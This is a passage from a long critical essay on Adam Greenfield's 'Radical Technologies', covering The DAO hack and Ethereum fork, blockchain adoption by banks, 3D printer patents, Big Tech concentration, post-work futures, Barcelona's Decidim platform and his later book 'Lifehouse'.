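The flaw was that when a member withdrew their share, the program sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. The attacker used a program that requested another payment as soon as one arrived, while the balance still showed the full amount. The attacker took 3.6 million ether this way, a loss that Pollock, in *reflections on the blockchain*, valued at about $50 million.

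One could reasonably ask whether this was theft, because if the code was the whole agreement, the attacker had kept to it. Mitchell (2016) points out in *Earl of Etherereums Case* that the attacker followed the fund's code exactly, and that machines belonging to many of the victims verified each step.

The fund's rules prevented anyone from spending the money for 27 days, which left time for debate. Pelican Crossing (2016) set out the two main proposals. In a soft fork, the network's computers would refuse to process payments from the attacker's address. In a hard fork, they would adopt new rules that undid the loss. Researchers then showed that the soft fork would expose the network to a different attack, which left only the more drastic hard fork. In a poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87 percent of the vote favoured the hard fork, but participants held only about a twentieth of all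 ether.

The hard fork took effect on 20 July. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), written by an investor that week, presents it as the developers acting with the community's support. The fork left the attacker's transactions in the record and inserted a transfer that the old rules would have rejected, moving the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused the change and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. But Myers observes in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that once people had to choose between the versions, human choice decided which code was law, even for those who chose to change nothing.

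According to Fox's review of *Radical Technologies*, Greenfield argues that organisations like the DAO obscure who owns and controls them and take no account of human foibles. Ludlam's review adds that the book treats such experiments as made in good faith and leaves open that a useful tool for collective decisions could still emerge. The DAO's history supports the charge of obscurity, because most of its investors did not know who could change the rules until someone did so.

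The 2016 rescue of The DAO, an investment fund built on Ethereum, is weak evidence that insiders always rescue themselves. The fund held about 14 percent of all ether, so many influential people had money at stake. But in November 2017, a user accidentally froze more than $150 million of ether in wallets built by Parity, a company founded by an Ethereum co-founder, and ether holders voted against a rescue the following year. The technology was the same in both cases, so the opposite decisions suggest that politics settled both.

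Defenders of blockchain have one good reply. Anyone who disliked the fork could keep their coins and continue under the old rules, whereas citizens who lose a vote cannot keep living under the old laws. But Ethereum Classic, the chain that kept the old rules, was less secure because it attracted far less computing power. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained a majority of that power and rewrote recent payments. Bentham's Gaze's *Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence* recommends that contracts guarding large sums include an outside, possibly social, check before the money moves. This is sensible, and it means giving up the claim that smart contracts have replaced human judgment.

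### Banks and governments take it up

Greenfield predicted that blockchain would suit the powerful. The Guardian's review, quoted in Boing Boing's *An important, lyrical, critical book about the future of "Smart Cities"*, cites his line that blockchain serves "very long-standing desires on the part of very powerful institutions". One guest at the London event had just met officials at the British Treasury and found them sceptical but interested. Greenfield said the officials should ask whether an older technology would do the job.

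The Australian stock exchange abandoned a blockchain system in 2022 and wrote off about 250 million Australian dollars. Soon afterwards, Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, their blockchain ledger for shipping, because it had too few users.

The prediction looks much better from 2025 on. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for dollars. In September Swift, the messaging network for international bank payments, announced a shared ledger developed with more than thirty financial institutions. JPMorgan began offering large clients a token representing bank deposits on a public blockchain. In February 2026 the British Treasury chose HSBC's platform for a trial of digital government bonds.

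What these institutions captured is less clear. Pollock noticed in 2016 that most of the projects under discussion discarded the novel parts, the smart contracts or the "trustless" agreement between strangers, and kept a fairly ordinary shared database. A bank that buys such a database hasn't captured anything. Stablecoins are a better example of capture, because they circulate on public networks, a technology meant to put money beyond the reach of companies and states. Yet American law requires issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens on a lawful order, so both companies and states can block this money.

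Bitcoin itself still works without anyone's permission. Kevin Werbach, a lawyer who recommends the book in Five Books' *Books by Adam Greenfield*, reads Greenfield as describing a technology that can either break up central control or extend it. On that reading, the banks' arrival was likely but not built into the technology. Greenfield should also have mixed feelings about the technology's capture. If its makers wanted to shrink the state, a legislature that brings their invention under public law has captured it, but he has less reason to mind.

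### 3D printing and the Stratasys patents

Greenfield told Lawrence that digital fabrication comes closest of all the technologies in the book to making utopian ambitions achievable, because it could in principle let almost anyone shape matter. He thinks enthusiasts ignore what would have to come first:

- very cheap energy
- cheap or free material to print with, from sustainable sources
- labour to assemble the parts, which somebody has to pay for
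- the skill to design an object in three dimensions

He admitted that even after years of working with such technologies, he could not design a spoon himself. He said that until somebody solves these problems, the market "has nothing to worry about".

Free online libraries of designs have eased the shortage of skill, since a household can download a design for a spoon instead of drawing one. Printing is still slow. In the spring of 2020 volunteers printed frames for medical face shields, often taking hours over each batch, until factories could mould them in seconds. The volunteers' work mattered for a few weeks because the market had failed. That fits Fox's summary of the book, in which printing becomes a limited source of bespoke or illegal goods. Established companies control much of even the bespoke trade. Hearing-aid manufacturers, for example, own the printers that now make nearly all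 custom-fitted hearing-aid shells.

The history of the 3D printer is a clearer test of capture. In 1989 Scott Crump, a founder of Stratasys, applied for a patent on a printer that melts a plastic thread and lays it down in layers. While the patent lasted, the company's machines typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. In a passage on Goodreads, Greenfield compares Stratasys with James Watt, whose patents held back the steam engine until 1800. His complaint that 3D printing stood still is too sweeping. Engineers used the machines for prototypes throughout and other companies sold rival processes, although there was no cheap version for the home.

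Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to design a printer that anyone could copy and that could make many of its own parts. The Stratasys patent expired in 2009. That year MakerBot, founded by people from the RepRap community, began selling kits for about $750, and dozens of other makers followed.

Patent law gave Stratasys a monopoly for a fixed term, and no uprising was needed to end it. A legislature that wanted cheap printers sooner could have set a shorter term. This case counts against any view of capture as a one-way process.

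Greenfield could point to what happened next. MakerBot stopped publishing its full designs in 2012, and Stratasys bought the company in 2013 for about $400 million. In 2025 Josef Průša, whose printer business grew out of RepRap, declared open hardware in desktop printing dead, blaming subsidised Chinese competitors and the patents they file. Yet a good home printer now costs a few hundred dollars. The patent's expiry led to lasting, wider ownership of the machines, but it could not guarantee that the designs would stay open.

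### The Stacks and the labour beneath them

The name "Stacks" comes from the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who used it in *State of the World 2013*, an online conversation with the commentator Jon Lebkowsky. Gizmodo (2014) quotes the passage. Sterling thought it made less and less sense to talk about "the Internet" or "telephones", and more sense to study Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, which he saw as five vertical silos that were remaking the world in their image.

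A company that controls several layers can use each to protect the others. In the smartphone chapter of *Radical Technologies*, Greenfield points out that a new phone does little until its owner downloads apps, and that Apple's apps won't run on Google's system or Google's on Apple's. Developers write for the phones that people own, people buy the phones that have the apps, and anyone who switches leaves their purchases behind. Stratechery's *Modular versus Integrated* credits Apple's success to this kind of integration, but concedes that integration combined with network effects and scale can produce something much like a monopoly.

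Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes another, cheaper method, in which a company that dominates one layer encourages fierce competition in the layers next to it, so that prices there collapse and customers' money flows to the layer it controls. Google gives Android to phone makers, who compete on price, and earns its money from search and advertising. In August 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

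These companies buy labour cheaply. Greenfield predicted that if workers around Shenzhen won anything like Western wages or real bargaining power, manufacturers would take assembly elsewhere. Chinese wages did rise, and by mid-2025 most iPhones sold in the United States came from India, though tariffs and pandemic shutdowns also pushed Apple to move. Public Seminar notes that the book finds similar exploitation in the fulfilment centres behind connected devices. In December 2024, for example, a Senate committee's majority staff reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average, which Amazon disputed. Users rarely deal with the miners, assemblers and packers behind a product, and can't learn about these workers from its design.

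Spending has since become more concentrated. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) gives Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to thirty years and some unrelated items. Four of the five companies were on Sterling's list, some under earlier names.

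But the list has grown. Anthropic, an AI company that did not exist when *Radical Technologies* came out, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). It has ties to the older companies, since Amazon and Google both invested in it and supply it with computing power.

Greenfield told the London audience that when he joined Nokia, the company had 70 percent of the Chinese market for mobile devices and 80 percent of the Indian one. Apple and the makers of Android phones destroyed that position within a few years. The industry remained concentrated, but Nokia did not carry its dominance over to smartphones.

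Some of the people who build AI don't regard its pace as inevitable. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They evidently think governments could slow it, but their appeal suggests they don't expect any company to slow down alone, a view close to Greenfield's explanation of the insecure webcam.

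### Could anything count against capture?

Greenfield's thesis can explain such different outcomes that it may not predict any of them. If a bank adopts a blockchain, he can say that capital has captured it. He can also say that The DAO's makers were naive about power if it collapses, that hobbyists are too few to matter if they keep a printer design open, and that capital is still in control if a new company overthrows an old one.

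Greenfield meant this as a claim about evidence, which a counterexample could refute. In London he described himself as "kind of an empiricist", said that promising tools had been captured "every single" time over fifteen or twenty years, and promised to be the first to applaud anyone who showed him something different.

However, his sample was likely to confirm it. He said he had chosen the book's technologies because they were the most prominent in the media. Technologies usually get that attention because somebody with money is promoting them, so a survey of the most publicised ones will find many that serve investors.

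Two less publicised systems make a better test. Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991, runs most of the world's servers. Its licence lets anyone copy and change it, but requires those who distribute a changed version to share the source code. Large companies pay most of its developers, and do so for their own reasons. BCG's *Borges' Map* notes that IBM embraced open source to challenge Microsoft's position in server software. Linux also underlies Android, and therefore the location tracking that Greenfield objects to. By Beer's test, which judges a system by what it does, Linux serves the Stacks very well. Yet none of them can withdraw it from the others, or from a school that wants to use it for free.

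Wikipedia is harder for Greenfield to explain. A commercial web company funded its launch in 2001, and in 2002 most of its Spanish volunteers, alarmed by talk of advertising, copied the articles and left to start their own encyclopedia. Wikipedia never introduced the advertising, and a non-profit foundation took over in 2003. Readers' donations still provide most of its income. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8 percent in a year as search engines and AI companies answered readers' questions directly. These companies profit from the articles and may be weakening Wikipedia, but they don't control its content.

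The answer depends on what "capture" means. If a tool is captured whenever powerful companies benefit from it, then Linux, Wikipedia and public roads are all captured, and the word is no longer useful as a criticism. If capture means that the powerful gain control of a tool and turn it against its purpose, then Wikipedia has not been captured in more than twenty years, and the claim that capture happens "every single" time is false.

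Greenfield himself offered a narrower version of the thesis that is still defensible. Besides blaming capital, he told Lawrence that he and other early enthusiasts had failed to see that their technologies needed institutions to govern them in line with their values. If he is right, tools with binding protection, such as Linux's licence or Wikipedia's freedom to copy, should resist capture better than tools that rely on their founders' good intentions, which can be tested. MakerBot's founders, for example, had promised openness, but the company had no obligation to publish the design of its next printer.

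## Four futures and what Greenfield asks of the left

Greenfield closes *Radical Technologies* with four sketches of how people might live once machines do most of the work. In his review of the book, Ludlam repeats Greenfield's warning that these are possibilities, not predictions. Only one is hopeful, and Ludlam describes the other three as plausible, dystopian enlargements of present trends.

### Green Plenty and its opposite

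Greenfield calls the hopeful future Green Plenty. In it, automation has freed people to do as they like, and he describes the result as "more or less" Fully Automated Luxury Communism, the left-wing proposal to automate most work and share the abundance. Truthdig's *So-Called Luxury Communists Envision a Post-Work Society Ahead* quotes the proposal's best-known advocate, Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British outlet Novara Media, as demanding full automation and "common ownership of that which is automated". People would not have to sell their labour, because they would all own a share of whatever had replaced it. The demand leaves open who would govern, since a national state, a city or a federation of assemblies could each hold the machines in common.

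The *Guardian*'s review, quoted in Diritti Globali's *BOOK. ‘The Design of Everyday Life’ by Adam Greenfield*, describes the opposite possibility, in which people live under total surveillance and submit to networks of autonomous software agents, which might replace human governments.

Fox, in his review of *Radical Technologies*, compares the two extremes to *Manna*, a 2003 novella by Marshall Brain. In its American half, software directs fast-food workers through headsets, one small task at a time. Robots then replace the workers, and the rich who own the robots house the unemployed in guarded dormitories. In its Australian half, citizens hold equal shares in the robots and live well without jobs. But its rules forbid anonymity, and an implant can take control of someone's body to prevent a crime. Brain's good society therefore combines common ownership with total surveillance. To avoid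 that, Green Plenty needs rules about data as well as robot ownership.

Greenfield borrows the blogger Anne Amnesia's word "Unnecessariat" for people the economy no longer needs, and he expects there to be a lot of them. At the London event on *Radical Technologies*, he recalled advertising people who accepted that a machine could take a nurse's job but thought their own creative spark was safe. He told them he could generate new campaigns from all of twentieth-century advertising with a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that picks each word based on the ones before it. Far more capable language models now routinely write advertising copy.

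### Frase's four futures

The American writer Peter Frase had already sketched four futures after capitalism, first in *Four Futures*, an essay written in the months after Occupy Wall Street, and then in a 2016 book of the same name. Frase gets his four futures by combining the possible answers to two questions. P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day* explains that one is whether societies solve the ecological crisis at a tolerable cost, and the other is whether the rich keep their power.

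| Future | Resources | Who controls the machines | People without paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communism | Abundant | Everyone | Live on a universal income and do what they find worthwhile |
| Rentism | Abundant | Owners of patents and copyrights | Struggle to pay for the right to use the machines |
| Socialism | Scarce | Everyone, within ecological limits | Share limited resources fairly equally |
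| Exterminism | Scarce | A rich minority | Have no economic use, so the rich may get rid of them |

According to the New Statesman, Frase warns that people would still compete for status under communism, after class divisions had gone. Rentism is the future closest to the present. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, highlights the economist Richard Freeman's summary of it, that whoever owns the robots owns the world. Exterminism rests on the economist Wassily Leontief's 1983 comparison of workers to horses. Once engines had replaced horses, nobody had a reason to keep idle horses, and their number in the United States fell from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960.

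Frase holds automation constant across his four futures. Hinesight's *An interesting set of scenarios “after capitalism” from “Four Futures”* mildly objects that some people would call the degree of automation an uncertainty too. Greenfield also takes powerful machines for granted, and his most extreme futures differ mainly in who controls the machines and for what purpose. His hopeful future assumes plenty, as its name indicates. Frase's grid, by contrast, includes a world that is poor but fair, which matters if the climate turns out badly. Greenfield's later work is largely about how people could live decently in such a world.

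### Would people want a life without work?

Greenfield has doubts about Green Plenty, although it is the best of his four futures. He told Lawrence that people are not psychologically or culturally ready for full leisure, and that he could not picture nine billion people with a lot of free time. He said he needs a project himself and feels bad unless he is producing something useful to others. He also said that the very rich people he knows are not happy, and compared abundance to cheap calories, which arrived too suddenly for human bodies and caused widespread obesity.

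Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out the more sober version of the post-work case in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They make four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and an end to the belief that people must suffer to earn their living. They would reply to Greenfield that he treats work and wage labour as the same thing. Someone with a basic income can still write a book, coach a team or look after a parent, and can turn down a job that is no use to anyone. Frase makes the related point that, in his communism, pay for pleasant work eventually falls to zero because people are glad to do it for nothing, so only unpleasant jobs need paying for.

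This meets Greenfield's need for a project fairly well, but not his need to be useful to other people. If a machine does the job better, the volunteer's help is kind but unnecessary. Post-work writers can point to activities whose value depends on the person doing them, such as friendship, sport or raising a child, though not everyone who now takes pride in a skilled trade would be content with those.

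The evidence on abundance is mixed. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini reported in 2020 that winners of large Swedish lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. This counts against the idea that money makes people miserable. Earlier research found that most Swedish winners cut their work only modestly, which suggests that many people want to keep working when they could afford to do less. However, lottery winners still live among people with jobs, so these studies are limited evidence about a society without jobs. The comparison with obesity is weaker. In Britain and the United States, obesity is more common among the poor, which suggests that the problem is partly what food companies sell cheaply, not plenty itself.

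Greenfield also complained that the talk of luxury communism was too tongue-in-cheek to engage with seriously. Its promoters chose the name because it was hard to ignore, and Bastani has since made the argument in a book. In *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, Bastani (2020) traces the idea to Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to give way to another kind of society.

The two sides are closer on money than they look. Greenfield said in London that he loved the idea of a basic income, but only alongside universal healthcare and a right to housing. Otherwise private companies would take the money back in fees for services that the public used to provide. Srnicek and Williams had already said that a basic income must supplement the welfare state, not replace it. Bastani prefers free public services to cash payments, and *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, a critical review of his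 book, lists Universal Basic Services among the book's main proposals.

They differ more over how to get there. *A Brave New World in the Making*, a scholarly critique of luxury communism, describes a strategy of opportunistically speeding up features of existing capitalism. Greenfield rejects this approach, which is generally called accelerationism. He told the London audience that only people who are safe, housed and fed are in a position to say "let it all fly", because others bear the harm of the transition. Neither Srnicek and Williams nor Bastani proposes to leave people unprotected in the meantime, but the objection still counts against any plan in which layoffs come before public ownership.

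### What is "the human"?

Greenfield's doubts about leisure depend on a view of what human beings need, so they are open to Public Seminar's objection that the book never says what "the human" is. Besides the passage on Deep Blue, the reviewer cites Greenfield's remark that an algorithm can keep learning indefinitely while ageing people struggle to take in anything new. The reviewer also criticizes him for leaving out Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, two philosophers who argue that no firm boundary separates humans from the animals, tools and surroundings they live with.

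Greenfield conceded that this was "a fair critique" and hoped to answer it in full in his next book. His remarks in London make the problem worse, because they mean he can't object to a machine merely because it is not human. He had looked for something that only humans do and had found "very little". He regards birdsong and whale song as creative, expects machines to make art for something indistinguishable from pleasure, and thinks the law will have to decide what rights such beings have.

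He gave a better answer elsewhere in the same conversation. When asked about accidents in complex systems, he praised engineers who accept that people make mistakes and design around human frailty instead of demanding perfection. He can therefore object to a workplace or a city that treats people as faulty components without having to show that people are unique. Most of the book's political argument doesn't depend even on this point about frailty. A cashier who cannot find out what the camera beside her is for has lost some control over her working life, whether or not anything about her is distinctively human. The objection is more serious for the chapter on artificial intelligence and for his claim that abundance is bad for the psyche.

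### What the left should learn and own

Near the end of the book, in a passage that Fox quotes, Greenfield writes that people on the left "absolutely cannot allow their eyes to glaze over" when conversation turns to technology. He told Lawrence that the left needs people who understand how programs exchange data, how the shape of a network affects what flows through it, and how companies govern themselves. He finds the demand that everyone learn to code fatuous. Many left-wingers have a humanities background and avoid these technical and corporate subjects, which he thinks leaves them to authoritarians and libertarians.

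Greenfield also wants the left to ask who benefits from every technology "for good", what its drawbacks are and who bears them. This applies to the left's own plans. A city that replaces its buses with driverless ones has to ask what will happen to the drivers, even if it owns the buses.

Greenfield is hopeful but vague about ownership. He prefers cooperatives to companies funded by venture capital, because cooperatives look after resources for the long term while investors want a large, quick return. He called Uber, his example of a venture-funded company, little more than a Ponzi scheme. That description has dated, since Uber reported an operating profit for 2023, but his complaint that it drew passengers away from public transport still applies. He admitted that he lacked the imagination to say what a cooperative on the scale of a network would look like.

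Bastani is more specific, and his near-term proposals are ones that Greenfield, as a municipalist, could have endorsed. Bastani's book is better known for asteroid mining, but he also wants councils to buy from local worker-owned firms. He points to Preston, in the north of England, where the council persuaded large institutions such as the university and the police to spend more locally. Their spending in the city rose from £38 million in 2013 to £111 million in 2017.

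Instead he recommended neighbourhood councils, face-to-face organising and *Democratic Confederalism*, a book by Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK. Öcalan's followers in north-east Syria (also called Rojava) had set up communes and councils in which men and women shared the leading posts. Greenfield told the London audience that if people could do this during a war, people living in comfort could do it too. But the war may have made it easier, because the Syrian state had largely withdrawn from the area, while a neighbourhood assembly in London would face a functioning government from the start. In March 2025 the commander of the region's forces agreed to merge its institutions into the Syrian state.

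### Open data after Gamergate

Greenfield had campaigned for years for cities to publish their data freely, because residents generate it and the usual alternative was to hand it to a few corporate partners. He changed his mind after Gamergate, a campaign of online harassment that began in 2014 and mostly targeted women who made or wrote about video games. He concluded that if a public database contains a city worker's salary or home address, somebody will use it to hurt that worker. He told Lawrence that this should have been obvious to him, and asked what was left if neither closed nor open data turned out well.

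He suggested keeping the data free but logging every request on a shared ledger, so that anyone could see who had asked for what. He immediately worried that this was a technical fix for a social problem. Logging would also deter the wrong people, because a harasser can use a false name, while a tenant looking up a landlord may not want the landlord to know.

Distinguishing data about services from data about people would have helped Greenfield. A city can publish bus times and air quality readings without publishing anyone's address. The hard cases are records that seem to describe a service but also reveal personal details. In 2014 New York released records of 173 million taxi trips with the cab numbers disguised. A software developer quickly undid the disguise, and an analyst matched some trips to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. That case supports Greenfield's caution better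 than Gamergate does, because the city had tried to remove the personal details and failed.

### Decidim

By 2019 Greenfield was planning a book on municipalism, *Power at Human Scale*. The proposal, reposted in *Municipalism is "a lifeboat…"*, uses Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to measure success. The ladder runs from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. The places Greenfield planned to visit included Barcelona, which has the best working example of the kind of technology his programme calls for.

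The platform is called Decidim, Catalan for "we decide". Barcelona opened it in 2016, under a city government elected the year before on a municipalist programme. Residents can propose policies, comment on one another's proposals, arrange meetings and vote, then follow what the council does with the result. Anyone may copy the software, but an organisation that runs a modified version as a public service must share its changes. Those who use the software are also expected to accept a social contract, which requires them, among other things, to keep participants' personal data confidential. These terms give Decidim the binding protection that MakerBot's promises of openness lacked. A European research project used Decidim to test a petition whose signers could prove they lived in the city without revealing who they were. This is a more careful answer to Greenfield's question about data than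 a public log.

For the city's first four-year plan on the platform, around 40,000 people, or about one resident in forty, took part online or at meetings and made more than 10,000 proposals. In 2021 residents used Decidim to choose how to spend 30 million euros on neighbourhood projects, after the council had fixed the sum and checked which ideas were feasible. The municipalists lost the mayoralty in 2023, but the city kept the platform.

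The largest recent numbers come from France, where the National Assembly runs its petitions site on Decidim. In the summer of 2025, more than two million people signed a petition there against a farming law that would have allowed a banned pesticide back into use. Under the Assembly's rules, a petition that size can lead to a debate but cannot repeal a law. The Constitutional Council, a court, struck down the pesticide clause that August.

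On Arnstein's ladder the petition is consultation. The neighbourhood budget is somewhat higher, because residents made a real choice within limits that officials set, but neither is citizen control. Decidim nevertheless shows that Greenfield's programme can work, and it supplies details he left out, such as a licence, a budget and a public body to maintain the code. It also complicates his politics. The proposal for *Power at Human Scale* calls municipalism "non-statist", yet the platform exists because its supporters won an election and spent a city's money on programmers.

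### *Lifehouse*

Greenfield's next book, *Lifehouse* (2024), is about climate breakdown. Early that year, he argued on the podcast The Tao of WAO that industry has already released enough carbon to cause decades of trouble, and that hoping for rescue uses up energy people need to prepare. He wanted to call the book *Beyond Hope*, but his publisher thought the title was too depressing to sell.

A lifehouse is a local building where people can shelter from a storm, a fire or a power cut, share supplies and find one another. After reading a newspaper column at Easter 2023, Greenfield suggested using Britain's roughly 50,000 underused churches. He later added places such as closed schools. If the owners refused, he would consider cutting the chain on the gate. He calls himself a communitarian anarchist and an atheist, so he was surprised to hear from the official who manages the Church of England's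 buildings.

The idea came from an exercise bicycle that squatters on Avenue C wired to a battery after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, so that neighbours could pedal to charge their phones. People who came for the electricity stayed to swap news, and Greenfield thinks the company mattered more than the charging. He remembers the power being out for weeks, which was true in some coastal districts, but most of Lower Manhattan had power again within five days. A neighbourhood that copes well for that long may still not cope for a month.

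The book draws on Occupy Sandy, the volunteer relief effort that grew out of Occupy Wall Street. Its organisers used an Amazon wedding registry to let donors buy supplies such as blankets and torches. Greenfield had told Lawrence that Amazon was the most dangerous of the big technology companies. The volunteers were right to use it in an emergency, but their relief effort depended on Amazon's warehouses and deliveries.

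Much of *Lifehouse* continues the programme of 2017. It keeps the neighbourhood assemblies, the Spanish municipalists, the Kurdish example and the preference for organising people directly. It puts less weight on the demand that the left fight over advanced technology. Greenfield now lists basic income, along with carbon credits and cargo bikes, among the things that will not save us. Artificial intelligence hardly came up on the podcast, where one of the hosts left it for another conversation.

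His view of AI may help explain the change. In the proposal for *Power at Human Scale*, he wrote that most people do not understand the technologies that order their lives and that, with AI, they "cannot understand, even in principle". If he is right, the advice to study technical systems fails for the technology he fears most, and it makes sense to work instead on things a community can build and repair. But he gave up too much, because researchers have worked out some of the reasons for what AI models do, and courts can demand explanations from the companies that use them. A lifehouse also gives its neighbours no say over what their phones record, even if it keeps the phones charged through a blackout.
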